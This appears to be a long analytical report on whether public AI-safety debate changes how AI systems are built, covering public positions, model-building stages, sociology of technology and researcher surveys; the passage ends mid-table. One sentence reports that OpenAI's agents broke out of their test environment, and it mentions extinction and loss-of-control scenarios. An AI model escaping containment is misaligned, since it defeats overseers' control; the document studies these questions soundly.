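# Public debate and engineering practice in AI safety: whether headline arguments change how AI systems are built

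## What the question asks, and how each case is judged

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through error, misuse or behaviour their developers never intended. The public debate about it takes place in news media, social media, open letters and popular books. Practitioners do the work itself. They design, train, test or release AI systems in a company or a university. Commentators argue about AI in public without building the systems they discuss. One person can be both at different times. Jack Clark, for example, co-founded the AI company Anthropic and also writes a newsletter about the field.

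There is a lot of public debate about AI safety, but it may not change what practitioners do. Safety practices might instead spread mainly through the research community (researchers who read, review, cite and hire one another across companies and universities), through company staff, after incidents, or because a law requires them.

### Two conversations

In the autumn of 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate, with money at stake, about the dangers of AI. Pinker declined and wrote an open letter, which Alexander answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Alexander argued that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has outdone the last, and that nobody has a good reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of human ability. Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that one can extrapolate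 from animals through people to machines. He holds that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. According to Pinker, Alexander puts the chance that AI ends humanity between one in five and one in three.

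An engineer whose company is about to release a chatbot must decide how long the test conversations should run. Fifty exchanges take much longer to write and check than five, but the extra length can matter. In 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that went badly wrong in long conversations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a handful of turns. They add that Google had apparently never tried its Gemini image generator on historical figures before release. The engineer could read the whole exchange between Pinker and Alexander and still not know how long to make her test conversations.

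A good deal of discussion also falls between public debate and engineering practice. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of closed-door discussion among researchers, executives and policymakers, in which a long technical blog post carried more weight than the mainstream press. When an idea from those discussions is adopted years later, press coverage can wrongly appear to be the cause.

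### The public positions

Bruce Schneier (2023) counted three camps in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. By late 2026, describing the argument takes at least four, and several prominent people don't fit neatly into any one of them.

The first case is extinction risk. Many in this camp share the reasoning that Dan Williams lays out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). They expect AI systems to do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years. They expect this feedback loop to quickly produce machines far more capable than any person, which will transform the world soon after they arrive. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that nobody knows how to build such a system safely, and that trying with present methods would go catastrophically wrong. Geoffrey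 Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence.

**Present harms first.** Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, accept that long-term risks exist. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they object to multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size. By that method, a 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives counts as ten billion deaths and outweighs any present injustice, even though the 1% is somebody's opinion about an unprecedented event, not a figure derived from an observed frequency. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026),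 blames exaggerated claims about AI for its use in war and health care before it is ready. Eryk Salvaggio, in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), similarly argues that belief in coming superintelligence leads people to trust brittle systems too much today. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, partly agrees. He thinks fears of a takeover are overblown and, according to TVW, considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger.

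**AI as normal technology.** Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station because owners had to redesign their factories around it. They expect AI's effects to take decades too, since organisations adapt slowly and dangerous uses attract regulation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They oppose drastic measures that assume an uncontrollable superintelligence and prefer to make society resilient. Their view still leaves room for a red line, and in September 2026 Narayanan said that regulating a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human oversight, would be better than limiting computing power.

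**Build faster.** Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told a San Francisco conference that month to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which cites the Guardian. In the Chinese outlet Huxiu's account, *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), he argued that safety is an engineering problem. He said a company unsure of its system should fix it before release, but the industry should not slow down, and the market and existing product-liability law are enough to punish bad products. Huang's company sells the chips, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", the claim that committed users and managers trust a technology more than its makers or outsiders do, would predict confidence from someone in his position. President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according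 to Ana-Maria Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). A Townhall columnist argued in *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) that a slowdown would freeze competition and protect the two leading developers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, belongs to none of the four. The Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) quotes an essay in which he called a pause infeasible and undesirable but also asked for a slower pace. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an editorial in Breakthrough Journal, dismisses numerical estimates of doom but accepts that AI agents can do terrible damage without any will of their own. Such positions are a poor guide to engineering choices, since a follower of Hinton and a follower of Huang could both write the fifty-turn test for much the same reason.

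### How a model is built, and where a norm can enter

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how to limit harm when building, testing, documenting or releasing a system. Knowing roughly how a chatbot is made makes it easier to see where such a norm could be adopted.

Its core is a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text. Developers first gather web pages, books and computer code, then filter this data. A norm can apply even at this step, such as a rule to leave out instructions for making pathogens. In the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Pretraining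 a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) can use thousands of chips for months. The norms that matter at this stage concern whether to start the run, how large to make it and how to protect the weights from theft.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. People write example answers for it to imitate, and raters compare pairs of answers so that the developer can train it towards the ones the raters prefer. Much of the caution users notice, such as a refusal to help with a poison, comes from post-training. This stage usually costs far less than pretraining, and a team can often repeat parts of it within weeks.

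Before release, staff measure what the model can do and try to provoke it into misbehaving. A norm can determine which tests they run, what counts as a pass, whether outsiders take part, and who can stop a launch. A test can mislead if it doesn't resemble real use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the hospital-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That input helped the tool identify sepsis in old records, but a useful warning has to come before the doctor prescribes them.

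At release, the developer decides who gets access and whether to keep the weights on its own servers or publish them. It cannot take back weights it has published. After release, filters scan requests and answers, and staff investigate incidents and may withdraw a version. A developer can tighten a filter in an afternoon, but a new rule about pretraining data may not reach users for a year, so any claim about what caused a change has to allow for these different delays.

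### What counts as a change in practice

A change in practice is a change in training data, training method, testing, release, access or monitoring. Speeches, promises and a better reputation do not count. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord that pledged internal controls and voluntary external audits. Neither commitment changed any test on the day it was made. Each counts as a change in practice once an evaluator examines an unreleased model and the company acts differently as a result, such as by holding the model back.

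Written company policies are harder to place. A general statement such as "we take safety seriously" counts as talk. A policy that names a test, a threshold and a person who must sign off can constrain engineers' daily work, and it counts as practice if someone follows it. Practice can also change without any public statement, as when an engineer adds fifty-turn conversations to the test set and tells only three colleagues. Unannounced changes leave few traces, so the public record probably overstates the share of safety work that followed a public argument.

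### The routes by which debate could reach an engineer

If public debate influences an engineer's work, it must do so through some intermediate step. A disagreement between two authors about extinction does not by itself lead her to retrain a model.

Customers could change how AI systems are built by refusing to buy them. A hospital that has read about faulty medical advice may demand evidence before it signs a contract, leading the developer to add a test. Huang's confidence in the market depends on buyers being able to detect such faults, but Epic's hospitals could not do so until the tool was in use.

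Staff and recruits have a different kind of leverage because companies need their skills. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger TheZvi quotes Robert O'Callahan, who left a Google DeepMind team designing faster and cheaper AI chips because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. One resignation does not stop a chip from being built, but it may matter more if colleagues follow or if managers change course to keep them. Clark reports a statement by about 1,337 employees of AI companies who asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. These employees sought to influence decisions inside their own industry through the government.

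Managers control budgets and release dates, and they read the news but also respond to events inside their own companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described his company's agents breaking out of their test environment as a wake-up call, according to Huxiu. The incident prompted his remark, but it also drew press coverage, so the effects of the incident and the coverage are hard to separate.

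Regulators and courts can turn an argument into a legal obligation. TheZvi writes that Representative Greg Casar took up the extinction argument after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Salvaggio concedes that people who make this argument have persuaded lawmakers and journalists far better than sceptics have. But before a congressman's view can change how an AI system is tested, a bill has to be written and passed, a regulator has to apply it, and a company's compliance department has to act on it. Pressure from voters is also uneven. Even after a surge of interest in AI, the pollster David Shor ranked it 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters.

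The last route, researchers' own reading, is the hardest to trace. A student might read an essay about AI risk, choose a thesis topic because of it, and design a training method five years later. The influence need not favour safety. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that talk of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. If they are right, public debate shapes what practitioners try to build at least as much as what they guard against.

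### Why timing is not enough

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to schools. On 3 March a newspaper reports that the chatbot gave a pupil advice on extreme dieting, and television covers the story. On 24 March the company releases a version that declines such requests and shows a helpline number. Anyone who followed the news would credit the newspaper for the change.

The company's internal records show that the refusals would have arrived on 24 March even without the newspaper article. A school district had complained in November. An engineer wrote 400 test questions about eating disorders in December, the team retrained the model in January, and the new version passed on 20 February with its release date already fixed. The article does appear to have prompted the addition of the helpline number, which a manager asked for on 5 March with the article open on her desk. A rival whose chatbot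 no journalist had mentioned made the same change in April because a state law required it from May.

So the newspaper caused the helpline number to be added but had no part in the refusals, though both appeared on the same day. The two changes differ in their counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened without the event in question. Nobody can observe this directly, so the best approximation comes from dated documents and comparisons with companies that didn't face the same pressure. The length of the delay proves little either way, because an engineer who reads the article in March may apply its lesson to a model released two years later.

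The same five questions therefore apply to every case:

1. What exactly changed in the system or the process?
2. Did the change follow the pressure in time?
3. What reasons did those involved give?
4. What else could explain it: an incident, a law, the market, existing research?
5. Did it last?

The reasons people give need particular care, because a company may say that it listened to the public to flatter them, or deny that it gave way to pressure so as not to invite more. A note from the week of the decision is stronger evidence than an interview a year later, as is an admission that embarrasses the speaker compared with one that makes the speaker look good. We also consider whether a change lasted. The school chatbot's 400 questions would count for a great deal if every later version had to pass them, including versions built by engineers who had never heard of the newspaper story, but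 for little if the team dropped them at the next release to save time.

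## What the sociology of technology expects of practitioners and commentators

The five questions help judge a case once it is over. Sociologists of technology can suggest what to look for beforehand, because they have spent decades comparing what a technology's makers believe about it with what its users, promoters and opponents believe. Most of them studied older subjects, such as missiles, bicycles and climate models.

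### Missile engineers and the certainty trough

During the Cold War, American planners usually measured a nuclear missile's expected accuracy by its circular error probable, the radius of the circle inside which half the warheads should fall. In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie (1990) asked where such figures came from. Nobody had fired a missile at the Soviet Union, so engineers inferred the wartime figure from test flights over the Pacific and from laboratory tests of the gyroscopes and accelerometers that guide the missile.

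MacKenzie drew the attitudes he found as a curve of people's uncertainty against their distance from the work that produces the knowledge. The curve starts fairly high, with the engineers and testers who produced the accuracy figures. It drops among managers and war planners, who believed in the missile programme and relied on its figures but did not help produce them. It then climbs to its highest point among people who distrusted the whole institution or backed a rival weapon. The dip in the middle is the trough, where people are the most confident.

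Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, was at the far end of the certainty trough curve. He favoured bombers and made the supposed accuracy of missiles a campaign issue, according to a reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007).

The makers had practical reasons for their doubts. An engineer who helped to produce an accuracy figure knew how few flights lay behind it, and what her colleagues had to assume about gravity along an untested Arctic route. A planner saw only the figure in a table, and because he had to plan with it, he had little use for the doubts. Something similar could happen with the imaginary school chatbot. The engineer who wrote 400 test questions about eating disorders knows how many phrasings she left out, while the sales manager knows only that the model passed.

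*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) presents its curve as a schematic picture of a pattern that several pieces of research suggest, so it doesn't measure how much more a maker doubts than a manager. The reading group also objected that the horizontal axis mixes closeness to the work with politics. An air force officer who flies bombers may understand missiles well and still doubt them, because the two weapons compete for the same money. The objection applies to AI too. A researcher who resigns from an AI company in protest still knows how training works, but resigning would move her from one end of MacKenzie's curve to the other.

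A more damaging objection came from the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen's 2005 study of general circulation models, the computer programs that project how greenhouse gases will change the climate. She interviewed modellers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with, and observed them at work. She had trouble telling the models' makers from their users, since the work took place at several sites and the same scientists could be both. She also disputed the idea that makers are always the best judges of what they make, because she found that modellers were sometimes less able than some of a model's users to see its shortcomings.

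Both points matter for AI. A company's post-training team works on weights that a pretraining team produced, and a start-up may build its product on another company's model, so each is both a maker and a user. The Sydney chatbot also fits Lahsen's account better than MacKenzie's. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that its developers never expected long conversations, the makers were too confident and the public found the fault. Engineers can have private doubts about a system and still overlook the fault that turns out to matter.

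### The few who settle a dispute

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a dispute among physicists over gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. In 1969 Joseph Weber claimed he had detected them with large aluminium cylinders. Other laboratories built detectors and mostly found nothing. Their results could not settle the question by logic alone, because a detector that finds nothing may be a bad detector. Nobody could be sure what a good one should find without already knowing whether there were detectable waves. The physicists therefore had to judge one another's skill as well as the readings. By the mid-1970s nearly all of them had rejected Weber's claim.

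The "core set" is Collins's name for the small group of people whose own experiments or theories bear on a scientific dispute. They see how much judgement goes into the verdict. Textbooks and newspapers pass on the verdict without the arguments, so it looks more certain to people further from the research. Collins described this effect with a borrowed line of poetry, "distance lends enchantment". MacKenzie's curve adds hostile outsiders, who are less certain again.

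Some questions in AI safety have a core set in Collins's sense. A few dozen people might be able to say whether a particular test for dangerous biological knowledge measures what it is meant to measure, and they can rerun it and argue about the results. The chance that AI wipes out humanity has no core set, because no experiment bears on it directly. AI researchers gave widely scattered answers to that question in a large survey published in 2024. A company can therefore find expert opinion to follow on whether a test works, but opinions on extinction vary so much that it can choose which experts to follow.

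### Who counts as an expert, and what the machine is for

People also argue about who is entitled to an opinion. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for the effort to separate real science from everything else, usually to win authority or resources for those counted as scientists. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science and drew the line differently depending on the rival he faced. Tyndall stressed that science was useful and rested on evidence when he compared it with religion, but that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with the work of engineers and mechanics.

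Huang draws a line of this kind when he claims that safety is an engineering problem, because that leaves the decisions to engineers and their employers. Critics draw a different one when they discount the statements of anyone whose salary depends on AI. Neither line separates practitioners from commentators very well. For example, both groups signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in large training runs.

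Experts can have reasons other than self-interest for drawing a boundary between themselves and outsiders. According to Lahsen (2005), in *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*, political interests were behind an important part of the media campaigns that tried to shape public understanding of climate change in the United States from the early 1990s. Scientists targeted by such a campaign have good reason to ask who is speaking and on what evidence. But an engineer can use the same words, "they don't understand how this works", to dismiss either a paid campaign or a correct criticism, which makes influence harder to study.

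Other sociologists asked how a technology gets its form. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle as their example in 1984. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Many women and older men thought it was dangerous because it was easy to fall off. The two groups disagreed about what the bicycle was for, so they also disagreed about whether it had a fault.

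The air-filled tyre helped to end the argument. Its inventor meant it to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists didn't mind, and they laughed at the tyre until riders who used it started winning races. Racers then adopted it for speed, without having accepted the original argument for it. A safety technique could spread in the same way. A product team might ignore a method that a safety researcher invented to keep future systems under control, then adopt it because it makes today's chatbot more pleasant to use, without citing extinction as a reason.

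### Promises as a source of money and agendas

Debate about AI consists largely of claims about the future, and a branch of sociology studies how such claims affect the present. Harro van Lente, one of its founders, described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once enough people accept that a technology is coming, funders pay for work towards it, researchers frame their projects around it, and a laboratory that stays out appears to be falling behind. The chip industry is a well-known example. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Chip makers and their suppliers later planned around a version of that trend, which helped to keep it going.

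Artificial general intelligence has a similar effect. By promising AGI, a company can raise money for larger training runs, and its rivals then have to make a promise of their own. This is the background to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint that AGI is a poor research goal. Opponents can add to the effect. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about a technology but treats them as reasons for fear instead of hope. Some investors who read an essay warning of all-powerful AI within three years will disregard the danger and act only on the prediction that AI will be very powerful by then.

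In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) studied where exaggeration in medical news starts. For 41 clinical trials, they compared the article's abstract with the press release and a news story, looking for "spin", meaning wording that plays up the benefit of a treatment. Of the 17 abstracts with spin in their conclusions, 16 led to a press release and a news story with the same spin. Only three press releases added spin to an abstract that had none. So the spin usually came from the researchers, or whoever helped them write the abstract, rather than from journalists.

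The need for funding complicates the certainty trough, because a scientist may doubt her results in the laboratory and still oversell them in the abstract to win her next grant. An AI researcher's public statements are also weak evidence of what he believes about his system, whether he promises a cure for cancer or warns of a catastrophe. If promises mainly influence funding, public debate may have a large effect on how many people work on AI, and on which problems, without changing how anyone tests a model before release.

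### How norms travel among researchers

In the 1960s the historian Derek de Solla Price revived an old phrase, "invisible college", for a group of scientists in different places who trade drafts and meet at the same conferences. Diana Crane later studied such groups and found that a few very productive scientists connected the rest. Norms can spread through these groups without any announcement. For example, a reviewer asks for an extra test before accepting a paper, and the authors include it in their next paper too. One of their students then takes a job at a company and starts using the test there.

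Political science has a related concept, the epistemic community, which Peter Haas defined in 1992 as a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy they want adopted. The shared values and policy distinguish it from an ordinary research specialty, whose members may agree only on methods.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied the idea to AI safety in a 2024 study. They argued that overlapping circles of people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the long-term future and the risk of extinction had merged into one epistemic community. They described four mechanisms that hold it together:

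- **Online community-building** includes web forums and career advice. A computer science student who reads the forums can find a reason to work on AI risk there, and advisers can then point her to a job.
- **Forecasting** puts dates and probabilities on future AI, so members have something specific to argue about and plan around.
- **Research papers** turn the community's concerns into technical problems. Members also discuss the papers on the forums, where an engineer at an AI company may read them in her spare time.
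- **Prize competitions** pay people, including newcomers, to work on questions that the community considers important.

Money also made a difference. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for many projects of this kind. It closed when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that year, but the community survived.

Ahmed and colleagues use their four mechanisms to explain how the community sustains itself and gains influence. They show a plausible path from a forum post to a company's training team, since members went on to work in industry, universities and policy organisations. They did not compare companies that hired such people with companies that hired none, so we can't tell from the study how different the systems would have been without them. The distinction between public debate and the research community also seems less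 clear, since anyone can read a web forum.

If norms travel through personal ties, it matters who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this for safety and ethics researchers. By "safety" they meant work on controlling powerful systems and preventing catastrophe, and by "ethics" work on present harms such as bias. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They assigned papers with keywords from only one list to that field and classed the other 609 as mixed.

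They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with a single paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people from the same group. Longer chains of co-authors also showed the separation. A chain of five or fewer links connected a safety author to a given ethics author in only 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% if the group labels were shuffled at random.

The gap between safety and ethics authors is real, but it is less clean than the headline figure of 83.1% same-group links suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had used keywords from both lists and so counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links are within the same group. Those shares produce 83.1% overall if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. The calculation therefore seems either to leave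 out the mixed authors or to assign them to a side.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. The figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the split between safety and ethics. Co-authorship also misses influence through reading, and the data exclude the technical reports in which companies describe many of their models. The study is good evidence that there are fewer personal ties to spread a norm between the two fields than within each of them, but it can't show that the norm will fail to spread from one to the other.

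### When the press does reach scientists

All this suggests that researchers learn from other researchers and that newspapers matter little to them. The best evidence against that view comes from a study that drew on a strike, which the sociologist David Phillips and three colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. The University of California, San Diego, where Phillips taught, described the study's design in a press release (UCSD 1991).

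Phillips took articles that the medical journal had published in 1979 and compared those the *New York Times* had covered with uncovered articles of the same category from the same issue. Other scientists cited the covered articles more in each of the next ten years, including 73% more in the first.

The gap has two possible explanations. The newspaper may have brought the articles to scientists' attention, or its reporters may have been good at picking articles that scientists would have cited anyway. The strike allowed Phillips to separate the two. For about three months in 1978, the *Times* did not sell papers to the public, but its staff still wrote about medical articles in a reduced edition produced for the record, which almost nobody read. If the reporters were merely good at picking, the articles they chose during the strike should also have received extra citations, but Yavchitz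 and colleagues note in their summary of the study that they did not.

Three months of a weekly journal is about a dozen issues, and the *Times* covered only some of the articles in each. A comparison of so few articles could easily miss a real difference, so UCSD claimed too much when it announced that the strike comparison "disproves" the rival explanation. *How open science helps researchers succeed*, a review of the benefits of open publishing, calls the study small and the evidence for a citation advantage tentative.

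Later studies could not use a strike for comparison. *How do the media report cancer research?* looked for a similar effect from BBC coverage, but acknowledged that the lack of a strike made the counterfactual harder to establish. Anderson, Odom and colleagues (2020), in *A case study exploring associations between popular media attention of scientific research*, found a strong association between media attention and citations in 801 articles on exercise and sports medicine. They accounted for author and journal reputation, but good articles may still attract both journalists and scientists.

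In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), by Branch, Côté and colleagues, eleven scientists with large followings each promoted ten randomly chosen articles on Twitter. The study compared each article with four untweeted ones from the same journal and month. On the day of the tweet, people downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the others, though the average tweet sent only 18 people to the article. Three years later, the tweeted articles had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, differences small enough to be due to chance.

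Heavier promotion may increase citations more. In an earlier trial that Branch and colleagues review, a headache journal promoted 24 articles through press releases, graphics, social media and news outlets. After two years, the promoted articles had between 11% and 19% more citations than 24 others, depending on the database, though the 11% difference could also have been due to chance.

Prestige may explain why a newspaper could influence practitioners when a tweet does not. *Research on Reporting*, from the American science writers' association NASW, concludes that scientists seem to take coverage in the *Times* as a sign that research is important, even in their own specialty. Practitioners might likewise give an AI audit more weight if they hear about it from a major newspaper.

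Phillips's result doesn't carry over easily to the public argument about AI. The *Times* was reporting on particular articles in a respected medical journal, and a doctor who read about one could look it up. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a news story about a published audit, whereas an opinion column about extinction usually gives an engineer nothing to look up. Citations are also a much weaker outcome than a change in practice, because a researcher can cite an article and go on working as before.

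### Four predictions

Each of these predictions could turn out wrong in the cases.

1. **Insiders raise the problem first.** If MacKenzie is right, records from before a change should show researchers or testers worrying about a fault while managers were still confident. If Lahsen's objection carries over to AI, users or outside critics will often have found the fault before the makers did.

2. **Norms follow personal ties.** Rival companies whose researchers publish together or hire from one another should adopt a practice at about the same time, with or without press coverage. A practice should take longer to cross between safety and ethics. A company with no such ties that changes course straight after a wave of headlines would count against this prediction.

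3. **Public criticism works best when practitioners can check it.** A story about a named system, with a test that an engineer can rerun, should change more than a general warning. Gieryn's work suggests why: an engineer can dismiss a general warning as the opinion of someone who doesn't understand the technology, but that is harder to do with an error rate she has just reproduced.

4. **Practices last when they solve a second problem.** Like the air-filled tyre, a safety method should survive if it also makes the product better or helps to sell it. A practice that a company adopted only to answer its critics should weaken once they turn to something else.

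## What AI researchers worry about, and what engineers say changes their work

Most surveys of AI researchers measure their opinions, which can differ from what they do. Opinions are still a reasonable place to start, because if researchers worried mainly about the dangers that get the most headlines, that would be weak evidence that the public debate reaches them.

### The worries researchers name

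In June 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) emailed a survey to 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had recently published AI papers. The survey stayed open until late July. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 4,260 usable responses, which were 4.3% of the number invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of the people who answered, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in companies or the public sector.

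Researchers answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Of 3,718 answers, 10.6% were about malicious use, 9.9% about incorrect or inappropriate use, 8.8% about misinformation and 7.1% about jobs. Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers' opinions are far more varied than the public debate suggests.

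The 3% figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), and could have put a fear of losing control of a superintelligence in any of them. Together with existential risk, these categories come to at most 12%, since one answer could count in up to three. The team might also have counted a fear of engineered pandemics under malicious use. But even if all 12% had extinction in mind, a large majority of researchers worried most about something else.

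Researchers also ticked possible harms on a list that the team took from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Researchers and the public had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction. Although the researchers came from 92 countries, the team found no substantial differences when it looked at UK researchers separately.

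Nearly a quarter of the free-text answers concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. A practitioner who thinks the danger comes from users may see little reason to change how she trains models. However, two thirds of the researchers agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, so they weren't simply blaming users.

Researchers' worries also varied with what they expected AI to become. About half thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. Of those, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't believe AGI was inevitable. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

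### How a 5% chance of catastrophe fits with a different top worry

Surveys that ask for probabilities seem to produce much more alarming results. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

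AI Impacts ran the next edition in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that the median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The question received 1,489 answers, and about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in the survey. In 2023, a version of the question that specified that humans would be unable to control the AI had already produced a median of 10%, so the rise does not necessarily mean that alarm doubled in a year.

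Researchers who see a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe rarely name it as their greatest worry, which can happen when they answer by thinking about what they expect to happen. For example, a researcher might put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 5%, or about one in 2,000 each year if the risk is spread evenly. If she also thinks there is an 80% chance that AI-generated falsehoods will distort her country's next election, she may say that misinformation worries her most.

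Her answers would conflict only if she ranked dangers by multiplying their probability by the number of deaths. A five per cent chance of killing eight billion people equals 400 million expected deaths, far more than a distorted election would cause. Many people don't rank their worries this way, and Müller and Spielkamp argue that they shouldn't.

The same thing can happen with a group. Suppose 100 researchers each give extinction a 5% chance and rank it as their second-greatest worry. AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and the UCL team would report that nobody named it. If instead three researchers named extinction as their greatest worry and the other 97 gave it no chance, the UCL team would report 3% and AI Impacts a median of zero. So the UCL result doesn't refute the AI Impacts result, although a commentator could easily use it that way.

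Two surveys each asked one group of researchers about both misuse and catastrophe. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% were concerned about deepfakes, while between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to DailyAI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, while 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. A poll this small is weak evidence about the whole field.

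The probabilities are unreliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that different framings of a question produce substantially different results. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116.

Definitions of catastrophe vary too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. When a Swedish newspaper questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk of humanity's downfall at 60 to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said too little was known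 to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

Researchers also don't necessarily know the arguments behind the debate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources. This idea is one of the main arguments for extinction risk, and commentators have repeated it for well over a decade.

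### Researchers, the public and the missing laboratories

Other surveys compare AI experts with the public. Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by the risks and benefits they saw in AI. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts and more than 5,000 members of the public in the United States. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 practitioners with 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe.

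| Survey | View | Researchers or practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
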